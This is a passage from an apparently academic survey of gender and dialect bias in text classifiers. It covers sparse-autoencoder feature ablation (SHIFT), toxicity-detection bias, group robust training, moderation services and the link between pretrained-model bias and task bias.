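Reweighting requires some examples that contradict the cue. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) considered training data with no such examples. They used only the biographies of male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios, so a classifier could label every training example correctly from gender alone. They trained a linear classifier on the internal vectors of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

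The classifier had learned to classify mainly by gender. It got 61.9% of the professions right, but 87.4% of its answers matched the person's gender when "professor" was counted as male and "nurse" as female. These figures imply that it was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of the time for female professors and male nurses.

Their remedy, SHIFT, depends on a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a very large set:

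$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

The directions $v_i$ are called features, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in this input, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is what the sum fails to capture. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. The resulting features are often easier to interpret than single neurons, which may respond to several unrelated things. SHIFT then has four steps:

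1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the features with the largest effects.
2. Inspect the texts that activate each of these features most strongly, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still switched off.

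Marks and colleagues found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They used no further labelled data.

| Method | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender (ideal 50%) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
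| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Concept bottleneck probing, an earlier method, predicts the label only from how closely a text's vector matches a list of chosen concepts. SHIFT with retraining performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though the retraining used only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Single neurons could not replace the features. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons, and when they used the balanced data to find and remove the 55 most responsible for gender predictions, worst-group accuracy rose only to 41.5%.

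SHIFT relies on a person, rather than counterexamples, to judge which features a classifier should use. That judgement is easy when the task is to separate professors from nurses and gender is the only suspected spurious cue. In a classifier of all 28 occupations, a feature for childcare vocabulary would be harder to judge, since it could reflect either a person's gender or their job as a teacher.

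Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used the procedure to compare sparse autoencoders, scoring each by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

The three accuracies are those of the edited classifier, the original classifier and a classifier trained on the intended label. Using the figures from Marks and colleagues, SHIFT without retraining would score $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$. The language model's judgements agreed only moderately with human ones. Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession.

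Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, addressed the cost of finding influential features in larger models. Their method, CircuitLasso, fits a regression that predicts the label from the features and pushes most of the weights to zero. On Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT. Neither time includes the work of interpreting the features. They repeated the test with professors and nurses on two Gemma models:

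| Method | Gemma-2-2B, profession | Gemma-2-2B, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, profession | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |

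Without retraining, SHIFT brought the Gemma classifiers' agreement with gender close to 50% but barely improved their accuracy on professions. The classifiers had relied mostly on the gender features that SHIFT removed, so they needed retraining to use the remaining evidence. SHIFT's advantage over concept bottleneck probing, a simpler method that doesn't use a sparse autoencoder, also shrank on the larger model, where the simpler method matched the best worst-group accuracy.

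### Decodability and fairness across methods

Many of these remedies assume that a model will treat people more equally if its vectors contain less information about the protected attribute. Shen and colleagues tested this assumption by training models with several remedies and measuring both things. For decodability, they trained a small neural network to recover gender from each model's final vectors. These are some of their results for Bias in Bios, with their fairness scores converted to gaps:

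| Method | Accuracy on occupation | Root-mean-square gap | Gender recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 0.149 | 98.0% |
| INLP | 82.3% | 0.114 | 97.6% |
| Adversarial training | 81.9% | 0.094 | 88.6% |
| FairBatch | 82.2% | 0.105 | 98.0% |
| Contrastive training | 82.1% | 0.157 | 76.3% |
| Gate | 83.7% | 0.096 | 100.0% |

Adversarial training penalises the model whenever an opposing classifier can recover gender from its vectors. FairBatch changes how often each group appears in training to even out the model's performance. Contrastive training, Shen and colleagues' own method, pulls together the vectors of people in the same occupation and mixes those of men and women. It hid gender best but had the largest gap. FairBatch reduced the gap by almost a third without hiding gender at all.

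Across all the methods, the correlation between the fairness of the vectors and the fairness of the predictions was −0.222 for the biographies and 0.072 for a dataset of tweets. Shen and colleagues computed these figures from 20,000 random draws for each of five groups of methods. The draws came from distributions fitted to only five training runs per method, so they add no real evidence, and the exact correlations mean little. The individual results are more persuasive, because they include some models with high decodability and small gaps and others with low decodability and large gaps.

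The results for BLIND seem to conflict with those of Shen and colleagues. Orgad and Belinkov found that gender and race became harder to recover from BERT's vectors as they raised $\gamma$, and their earlier work with other colleagues had linked gender's decodability to several bias measures. But raising $\gamma$ strengthens a single remedy, while Shen and colleagues compared remedies that work in different ways. Decodability might fall along with bias as one remedy gets stronger and still be a poor guide to which of two different remedies is fairer.

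Gate is the clearest counterexample, because it takes the protected attribute, each person's gender, as an extra input. The model combines gender with the vector of the text, so a probe recovers gender perfectly. Balanced training keeps the model from learning that women are more often nurses. Gate had the highest accuracy of all the methods on both datasets, and its gaps were among the smallest.

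Giving a classifier people's gender can make its predictions more equal. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier scores biographies by their surgical vocabulary. Male surgeons average 7 and male physicians 5. Female surgeons, who write more modestly, average 5, and female physicians average 3. No single cut-off works for everyone, because a typical female surgeon has the same score as a typical male physician. Only a model that is given the person's gender can correct for this, by using a cut-off of 6 for men and 4 for women.

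Gate requires each person's gender to make a prediction, which may be unacceptable in hiring. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that organisations delete gender indicators partly to comply with regulations or laws. Changing the training data avoids this problem. Besides erasing gender with MUtE, Saillenfest used it to turn the vector of a man's biography into that of a corresponding woman's, and the reverse. A classifier trained on 50,000 original vectors and their 50,000 counterparts had a gap of 0.105, compared with 0.171 after ordinary training, and its accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. Erasing gender with MUtE had produced a similar gap but lowered accuracy by almost ten points. The augmented training data still contain gender, but gender no longer predicts occupation in them.

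Other recent methods also target the link between gender and occupation without removing the information itself. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that edits the weight updates during fine-tuning so that the model does not learn to rely on the cue but keeps its representation of the concept. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) examines whether switching off the features that connect gender with professions also damages a model's ability to recognise demographic information, such as the group a name suggests. One of its tests uses 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, including 240 in which the pronoun conflicts with the stereotype for the occupation. The paper reports that switching off these features reduced gender bias without harming the model's general competence.

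## Detecting toxic comments

The biography classifiers picked up gender from many scattered hints. In comment moderation, the spurious cue can be a single word that names a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", or the writer's dialect. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The researchers worked at Jigsaw, a Google sister company that builds software to detect such comments. Early versions of their classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

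### How identity words came to predict toxicity

Dixon and colleagues traced the fault to their training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had a similar share, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a comment containing the word was toxic:

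$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{P(\text{gay} \mid \text{toxic})\, P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})} = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

A direct count in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) supports this. Of 868 comments containing "gay", 57.4% were labeled toxic. Those labels may all have been correct, since people use the word as an insult, but the data had too few comments that used it in an ordinary way.

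The remedy was to add such text. For each overrepresented word, Dixon and colleagues added passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, until the word was no more common in toxic comments than in others. They did this separately for short and long comments because toxic ones tended to be short. This took 4,620 passages. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity words into templates such as "I am ..." and "I hate all ...". Their main score adds up how far the false-positive rate for each word $t$ departs from the overall rate:

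$$\sum_{t} \left| \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t \right|$$

The added passages reduced this sum by 29%, and the classifier ranked ordinary comments almost exactly as well as before. Adding the same number of random passages made the sum slightly larger. However, most of the variation between words remained, even on these very simple sentences.

Dixon and colleagues distinguish such a bias from unfairness, which depends on how a website uses the scores. If the site deletes every comment above a threshold, it excludes people who write about being gay from the discussion. If moderators instead read the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, comments by those same people appear sooner than everyone else's.

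### Dialect and the annotators' labels

More data can't solve the problem if the labels are wrong. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers who knew nothing about the people who wrote them. They used a word-based model to estimate the probability that each tweet was in African American English (AAE), a dialect that many but not all Black Americans use. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other.

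Classifiers trained on the tweets were much more likely to flag harmless ones if they were in AAE:

| Training data | Wrongly predicted label | AAE tweets | White-aligned English tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| About 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy did not reveal this. The classifier trained on the smaller collection correctly classified 94.3% of the AAE tweets but only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. The collection's creators had gathered the tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech database, and 77% of them were labeled "offensive". Harmless AAE tweets were probably so rare in the test data that mistakes on them barely affected the average.

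Sap and colleagues also applied the classifiers to tweets from people who had reported their own race. Tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be classified as offensive. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets from the two groups are equally toxic on average, which they acknowledge they did not test. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

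To see whether the annotators were responsible, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. Some crowdworkers saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and others were asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet judged that AAE tweets could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The figure fell to 33.1% among workers who were told the dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider race. Three quarters of all the workers were white, and some may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the words of the tweets had not changed, so the original labels partly reflected what annotators did not know about the speaker.

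*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to see toxicity in anti-Black language.

### A test with the same biased labels

Developers usually split one labelled collection into training and test data, so the annotators' mistakes appear in both. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 tweets in African American English (AAE), of which 100 are offensive. The annotators label those 100 as offensive, along with 300 of the 900 harmless ones. Classifier A copies the annotators' labels exactly, while classifier B flags only the 100 offensive tweets.

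| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the annotators' labels | 100% | 70% |
| True-positive rate according to those labels | 100% | 25% |
| False-positive rate according to those labels | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless tweets actually flagged | 33% | 0% |

Fairness scores are just as misleading here. If the annotators and both classifiers make no mistakes on tweets in other dialects, A appears to satisfy equalised odds perfectly, while B, which is right about every tweet, appears to have a true-positive-rate gap of 75 percentage points. A would also score higher on worst-group accuracy.

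The 46.3% figure from Sap and colleagues has the same limitation. It covers only AAE tweets that the annotators judged harmless, so it leaves out any harmless tweets that they marked as offensive.

### Remedies borrowed from language inference

In 2021, Zhou and colleagues tested whether methods for countering shortcuts in natural language inference also work for toxicity detection. They used 86,000 tweets, which are essentially the larger of the two collections above without its spam, and divided the words suspected of acting as shortcuts into three lists. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the same benchmark in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* and describe the lists as harmless identity words such as "gay", offensive identity words such as racial slurs, and swear words that do not refer to any group.

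One attempted remedy was learned-mixin, a method from Clark and colleagues that trains a main model alongside a deliberately weak one, which here received only the swear words. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and the false-positive rate on tweets with harmless identity words rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. The main model probably relied more on identity words once training discouraged it from using swear words. Serrano and colleagues suspected a similar substitution of one cue for another in SNLI.

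The loss of accuracy is easier to explain. Lu and colleagues found that 92% of the tweets containing "ass" in this collection were labeled toxic, as were 76% of those containing "black". Swearing is often real evidence of abuse, much as word overlap is real evidence about whether one sentence follows from another, so a remedy that treats the words as noise also discards that evidence.

Zhou and colleagues also tried two methods that filter the training data. AFLite repeatedly trains simple linear classifiers on random parts of the data, tests them on the rest, and removes the examples that they most often get right. The aim is to remove examples that a model can solve with a shortcut. DataMaps instead follows one model through $E$ passes over the data and averages the probability it gives to each example's label:

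$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i)$$

An example is easy if its average probability is high, hard if the average is low, and ambiguous if the probability varies a lot between passes. The researcher can then train a model on only one of these types. In these experiments, each filter kept a third of the tweets.

Neither filter reliably removed the bias. Both measure how easily a model can predict a label, not whether the label is correct. If annotators nearly always mark a certain AAE expression as offensive, those wrong labels are easy to predict. Wrong labels that appear only occasionally look like hard examples, which a filter may keep.

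Zhou and colleagues found that correcting the labels reduced false positives on AAE tweets more than learned-mixin or the filters did. They had the language model GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a tweet had a toxic label but a classifier labeled the rewritten version harmless, they changed the tweet's label. They presented this as a proof of concept, since both GPT-3 and the classifier may have biases of their own, and rewriting a tweet can remove an insult along with the dialect.

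They attribute the result to a difference between the two tasks. In language inference, the cues are mostly accidents of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences, and the contradictions they wrote were real. The link between AAE and toxicity comes from social attitudes and affects how annotators judge the text. Discounting a cue can help when the labels are right, but if the cue has influenced the labels, the model still learns to reproduce them.

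Lu and colleagues accept that suspicious words can be useful evidence and try to remove only their misleading effect. Their model combines three predictions, based on the whole sentence, the listed words alone, and the words in the context of the sentence. After training, they subtract the score that the words would produce without any sentence:

$$\text{score} = Y(\text{sentence},\, \text{words}) - Y(\text{no sentence},\, \text{words})$$

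A swear word therefore counts only to the extent that its context makes it toxic. They report better accuracy and lower false-positive rates than earlier methods, including learned-mixin. But they calculated those rates from the collection's original labels, so the results do not show whether the method helps with tweets that annotators wrongly marked as toxic.

### Training for the worst-off group

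Another approach is to make errors on small groups more costly during training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to neural networks, minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. For toxicity, one group might be harmless comments that mention an identity, and another might be toxic comments that mention none. In practice, the program gives every group a weight, multiplies it by $e^{\eta L_g}$ after computing the group's loss $L_g$, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The constant $\eta$ sets how quickly the weights change. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence until the model does better on them.

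This method can fail when a large network memorises the training data, because the loss is then close to zero for every group and there is almost nothing to gain by reducing the highest group loss. On MultiNLI, group DRO with standard settings reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.4%, less than a point better than ordinary training. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, group DRO reached 77.7% and ordinary training 66.0%, while group DRO's average accuracy was only 1.4 points lower.

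Group DRO also needs to know the group of every training example, so someone has to record which identities each comment mentions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid most of this work:

1. Train an ordinary model for a short time and collect the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong.
2. Train a new model, counting each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times:

$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

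The reasoning is that a briefly trained model relies on shortcuts, so its mistakes should include many examples that contradict them.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity and for the identities they mention. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) had introduced the dataset to measure bias on real comments instead of templates. The usual evaluation covers eight identities, such as female, Muslim and Black, and calculates accuracy separately for the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each one. The resulting 16 groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

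| Method | Group labels for training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 92.6% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.9% | 69.9% |

The first model's mistakes included 96.9% of the training examples in the group where ordinary training did worst. That group made up 7.8% of the mistakes but only 0.9% of the training data.

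Just Train Twice still needs group labels for a smaller validation set to choose settings such as $\lambda$. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below the 72.6% from ordinary training.

Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as group DRO on CivilComments. Much of the improvement may therefore come from correcting for the rarity of toxic comments rather than from breaking the link between toxicity and identity.

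Progress since then has been modest. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists results for a dozen methods on CivilComments. LEIA, a 2026 method, has the highest worst-group accuracy at 72.9%, which is 3.6 points above Just Train Twice.

Other recent work confirms that identity words still strongly affect the predictions of classifiers trained on this dataset. The automatic search in *UNMASK* selected ten cues in CivilComments, six of which contained the names of identity groups. BERT and RoBERTa relied on all ten. Removing the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups from comments changed the predicted probability by 52 percentage points for BERT and 51 for RoBERTa. A classifier examined in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) was least accurate on non-toxic comments that mentioned Black people. Its accuracy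 on these comments was 44.0%, which means it labelled more than half of them toxic.

### Wrong labels and high losses

Both group DRO and Just Train Twice give more weight to data with high loss, but wrong labels also produce high loss. If a model correctly treats a greeting in AAE as harmless but an annotator marked it as offensive, Just Train Twice counts this as a mistake and gives the mislabeled example more weight.

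When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels at random on the bird photographs, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2%. They then confined the wrong labels to the small groups that contradict the cue, which is closer to what happens with dialect, and tested a method that corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours. The method's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5% as the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%.

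Their own method, POTER, still reached 78.3% at the highest level of noise. It gives more weight to training examples whose vectors resemble those of trusted examples with the same label, and does not use the loss. The trusted examples come from a small validation set, mostly from groups that contradict the cue. An image of a land bird mislabelled as a water bird has a vector unlike those of the trusted water birds, so it receives little weight.

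This only works if the trusted labels are right. An expert can determine the correct label for a photograph of a bird, but for tweets a developer would need labels from people who know the dialect and its norms, and even they may disagree. The experiments also flipped labels at random within each group, whereas annotators' mistakes are tied to particular words and expressions, which makes them easier for a model to learn.

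### Newer moderation systems

Commercial services and large language models now do much of the detection, and they show some of the same faults. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati, et al., 2025) tested five moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw, with five million queries. The services often relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech, which can cause errors in both directions because these words are common in harmless posts and can be absent from hateful ones. The services flagged too many posts that argued against hate speech or used reclaimed slurs, and they missed hate speech expressed through hints and stereotypes. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did somewhat better than the rest.

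Accuracy can hide such errors even when the labels are correct. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked language models whether to flag each of about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. Half of the items were harmful.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
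| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% |

Gemma and GPT-5.4-mini have similar accuracy, but Gemma flags almost three times as many harmless items. Llama also flagged a harmless personal disclosure, and OLMo did not flag a statement that excluded a group without using a slur. Only some of the items concern social groups, so the table shows how cautious each model is, not how it treats any particular group. Most of the models are also small by the standards of late 2026.

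Developers can instead use guard models, which are trained specifically for moderation. In Hu's test, guard models raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful content of kinds they were not designed to detect. Guard models also disagree about what to flag. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured agreement among three of them using Cohen's kappa. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard, partly because Llama Guard's policy gives much weight to privacy and intellectual property. A developer who uses one guard model's decisions as labels for another therefore also adopts the first model's policy.

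Evidence on dialect is more limited. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that the average toxicity score from toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, was 1.8 times as high for texts in African American English (AAE) as for texts in standard American English. Comparing average scores does not separate the effect of dialect from differences in content.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used paired texts to examine reward models. The models were about 4% less accurate on average at matching human preferences when the texts were in African American Language, the paper's term for the dialect. They also often preferred the mainstream English version of a text. Developers train chatbots to produce answers that reward models score highly, so such a preference can influence how a chatbot writes as well as which comments a moderator removes.

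## Does bias in a pretrained model predict bias in a task?

Developers of biography classifiers and toxicity detectors usually start from word vectors or a language model that someone else has pretrained. If bias in the pretrained part carried over into the finished system, repairing that part once would improve every system built on it. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, call the idea that bias carries over the bias transfer hypothesis. Researchers usually test it by measuring bias with an intrinsic metric on the pretrained model and an extrinsic metric on the task, then checking whether the two scores rise and fall together.

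### WinoBias and the first large test

Many of these studies use WinoBias, a challenge set for coreference published in 2018. One of its sentences is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." "He" refers to the physician, which fits the stereotype that physicians are men. In a second version the pronoun is "she", and the right answer is still the physician. A system's bias is its score on the stereotypical versions minus its score on the others, so a system that scores 90% and 70% has a bias of 20 points. Half of the 3,160 sentences, including this one, require a reader to understand the situation to resolve the pronoun. In the other half, grammar is enough. For example, in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", "him" cannot refer to the secretary.

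*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* tested whether the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) predicts bias in tasks that use static embeddings. To get embeddings with many levels of bias, the researchers both increased and reduced it, using two methods. One method removed up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that either matched a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or contradicted one. The other edited the finished vectors, pushing "she" and "housekeeper" apart and pulling "she" and "analyst" together, or the reverse. Both methods move whole neighbourhoods of words. Removing the gender direction instead might have changed little besides the WEAT score, because Gonen and Goldberg found that it leaves those neighbourhoods largely intact.

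The researchers then trained a coreference system for English and hate speech detectors for English and Spanish, keeping the word vectors fixed. They trained hundreds of models using word2vec and fastText, which also takes account of fragments of a word's spelling. For each model, they measured the gap between groups in recall (the true-positive rate) and in precision (the share of positive answers that are right).

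No relationship held across all these conditions. The clearest relationship was in coreference with word2vec, where WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps, but with fastText there was no correlation. For English hate speech, the correlation with the recall gap was moderately positive when the researchers had edited the vectors and moderately negative when they had edited the training text. In Spanish, there was no positive correlation overall for either bias against women or bias against migrants.

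The choice of embedding could reverse the direction of bias even before any editing. With fastText, the English detector's precision was ten points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, but with word2vec it was four points lower.

### Measuring the same bias on both sides

The two metrics in these experiments often measured different stereotypes. For instance, one WEAT list compares mathematical words with artistic ones, while WinoBias concerns jobs. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) therefore took the words for WEAT from the task's data. For WinoBias, they used its stereotypically male and female jobs and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they looked for words that were unusually common in hateful tweets or in tweets about one group, then chose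 from them by hand.

They generated 45 embeddings with different levels of bias and repeated the comparison. The table gives the rank correlation between WEAT and the gap in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The usual lists are the three that researchers normally use for the type of bias being measured.

| Task | word2vec, usual lists | word2vec, matched words | fastText, usual lists | fastText, matched words |
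|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, situation needed | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.83 | −0.12 to −0.10 | 0.91 |
| WinoBias, grammar sufficient | −0.14 to −0.09 | 0.91 | −0.20 to −0.17 | 0.89 |
| Hate speech, men and women as targets | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Hate speech, white and African American English | −0.05 to −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 to −0.01 | −0.23 |

Matching the words raised the correlation from almost none to very strong for coreference, but made little difference for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ in how directly they depend on single words. A coreference system has to link a pronoun to a job, which is close to what WEAT measures, while a hate speech detector has to judge a whole tweet, which can contain a hateful word without being hateful.

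The F1 gap can also hide an effect. If an embedding places words typical of African American English near hateful ones, the detector will flag more tweets in that dialect. It will catch more real hate speech but raise more false alarms, so recall rises, precision falls and F1 may barely change. With word2vec, the correlations with the precision and recall gaps had the expected signs (0.24 and −0.20), but neither was statistically significant.

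The strong result for coreference has two limits. First, the improvement does not come from the metric alone, because Katô and Miyao changed the words they used to edit the embeddings as well as the words in the metric. In the matched experiment, they pushed job words directly towards or away from gendered words. Second, a system using an embedding with a neutral WEAT score of zero was still biased, with an F1 gap of around 0.1 on WinoBias.

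### Nineteen pretrained models

Contextual models require other intrinsic metrics, because a word no longer has a single vector. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared three of them across 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2:

- **CEAT** adapts WEAT to vectors computed in context.
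- **The increased log probability score** measures how much more likely a word such as "happy" becomes in a template when the sentence mentions a particular group.
- **StereoSet** consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one attribute, such as one that calls an Iranian man a terrorist and one that calls him hardworking. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability.

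For the tasks, they fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and compared false-positive rates for comments that mentioned different groups. They also had the models continue Wikipedia sentences from the BOLD dataset about people of different genders, races and religions, and used classifiers to rate the continuations for sentiment, toxicity and stereotypes. For each metric, they calculated how much a model's scores varied between groups, then correlated this variance across models.

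The 24 correlations for toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and only a few were significantly positive. StereoSet had no significant correlation with the stereotypes in generated text. Matching the metrics helped here too. When Cao and colleagues replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with words typical of harmless and toxic comments, its correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender. But it stayed at 0.41 for race, and most of the other correlations were still not significant.

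These figures are imprecise. Seven of the models were unsuitable for generating text, which left 12 for the comparisons that required it. With 12 models, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. The models also differ in size, design and training data, any of which could affect one metric and not the other. Katô and Miyao point out that none of the models had been debiased, so the sample may not have covered a wide range of bias.

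Faulty test data can also weaken correlations, since errors in either metric tend to hide a real relationship. In 2021, Blodgett and other colleagues examined several fairness datasets, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a similar collection of paired sentences. They found inconsistencies in how such datasets frame stereotypes and how their creators collected the sentences, so a score may not reflect the intended bias. This problem could affect both sides of the comparison by Cao and colleagues, because they trained their classifier for stereotypes in generated text partly on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. They also found that some of BOLD's prompts about religion already contained toxic or stereotyped content. Removing the most extreme prompts changed the correlation between CEAT and the sentiment of the generated text from −0.42 to 0.11.

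### The role of the fine-tuning data

Steed and colleagues used RoBERTa to test what happens when a developer changes the bias of one model, which correlations between different models cannot show. They used the scrubbed biographies from Bias in Bios and the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had collected. Before fine-tuning, they added random noise to the pretrained model's word embeddings, removed a bias direction from the embeddings to varying degrees, or replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones.

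These changes made little difference to the biography task. Removing the bias direction weakened the association between pronouns and occupations as intended, but the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. A model with no pretraining had almost the same pattern of gender gaps across the 28 occupations as the pretrained one, with a correlation of 0.93. For the comments, the correlation was 0.64.

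Without any changes, though, the association between an occupation and "she" in RoBERTa did predict the gap for that occupation, with a correlation of 0.43. Steed and colleagues suspected a common cause, since both the pretraining text and the biographies reflect who holds which jobs. They used a regression to separate the two influences:

$$\log \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{y,\text{she}}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{y,\text{he}}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 B_y + \beta_2 \pi_y + \text{controls}$$

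Here $B_y$ is the strength of the pretrained model's association between occupation $y$ and "she" rather than "he", and $\pi_y$ is the share of biographies in that occupation that use "she". The controls account for differences between versions of the model and between the templates used to measure $B_y$. A 10% increase in $\pi_y$ raised the ratio of true-positive rates by 6.5%. Lowering $B_y$ by 0.3, about as much as debiasing did for nurses, changed the ratio by only 0.5%, in the opposite direction from the one hypothesized.

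For the comments, the pretrained model had more influence. An increase of one standard deviation in its negative associations with an identity word raised the false-positive rate by 3.7%. A 10% increase in the share of the word's mentions that were toxic raised that rate by 6.3%.

Balancing the fine-tuning data did not close the gaps. After Steed and colleagues gave each occupation equal numbers of men and women, the pattern of gaps had a correlation of 0.94 with the original, which suggests that the share of women in the data did not cause them. Deleting every comment that mentioned an identity word from the fine-tuning data didn't help the pretrained model much. It still classified the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because of how people use the word in the pretraining text. A model without pretraining lost its original pattern of bias when the fine-tuning data contained no identity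 words, but a few mentions were enough to bring it back.

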